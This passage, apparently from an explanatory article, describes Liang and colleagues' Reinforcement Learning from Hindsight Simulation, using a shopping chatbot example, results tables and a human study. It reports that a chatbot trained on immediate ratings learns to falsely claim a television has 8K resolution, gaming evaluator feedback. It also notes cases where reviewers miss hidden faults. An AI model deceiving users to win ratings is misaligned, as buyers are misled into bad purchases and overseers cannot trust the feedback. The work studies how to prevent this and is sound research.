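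Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on offer has it. As before, buying the cheapest suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. One chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K, and the shopper buys it, 90% sure that it does. Another tells the truth, and she buys nothing. If she rates the conversations immediately, the dishonest one seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the honest one 0. Once she knows the outcomes, the dishonest one is worth −1 and the honest one is still worth 0.

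Waiting for real outcomes could be slow, and some could hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). After each conversation, a simulated shopper decides what to buy, and a language model generates the consequences, such as whether the product meets the shopper's requirement. The evaluator gives feedback only after seeing these consequences.

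The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because random errors make the feedback less accurate without rewarding lies. The chatbot's claims may affect what the shopper buys, but they must not affect whether the product turns out to have 8K. If the simulator treated those claims as true, the chatbot would again have an incentive to lie, so Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input.

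They also prove that feedback improves as the evaluator sees further ahead. If the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, the rewards still out of sight can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N = 0, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. The bound assumes that the evaluator judges the visible part correctly.

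The table shows the results for one of the chatbots with simulated shoppers. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Shoppers' satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Hindsight feedback made the shoppers less satisfied but better off. Even the less accurate simulator gave most of the benefit. In chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses, immediate feedback also lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised it.

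In the experiment with 200 people, participants gave the chatbot trained with hindsight an average rating of 3.69 out of 5 before they knew whether the product met their requirement, and 3.71 afterward. Their average rating of the other chatbot fell sharply after learning this. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 23% for the chatbot trained with hindsight and 64% for the other.

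Hindsight feedback supplies a missing observation by showing the evaluator an outcome that was hidden during the conversation. It also makes some faulty inferences irrelevant. A shopper who couldn't check the chatbot's claim and one who should have doubted it can both later see that the television lacks 8K, so the developer doesn't need to know which of them gave the rating.

Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome can't correct a mistake about something that the outcome doesn't reveal or that the evaluator misreads again. A reviewer who misses a security hole will still approve the program if the simulation shows it running normally and ends before anyone attacks it. The kitchen owner who took the haze for a trick of the light may make the same mistake when she sees it a week later. Showing her the counter again won't help, but a simulation in which someone falls ill after eating the dough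 might.
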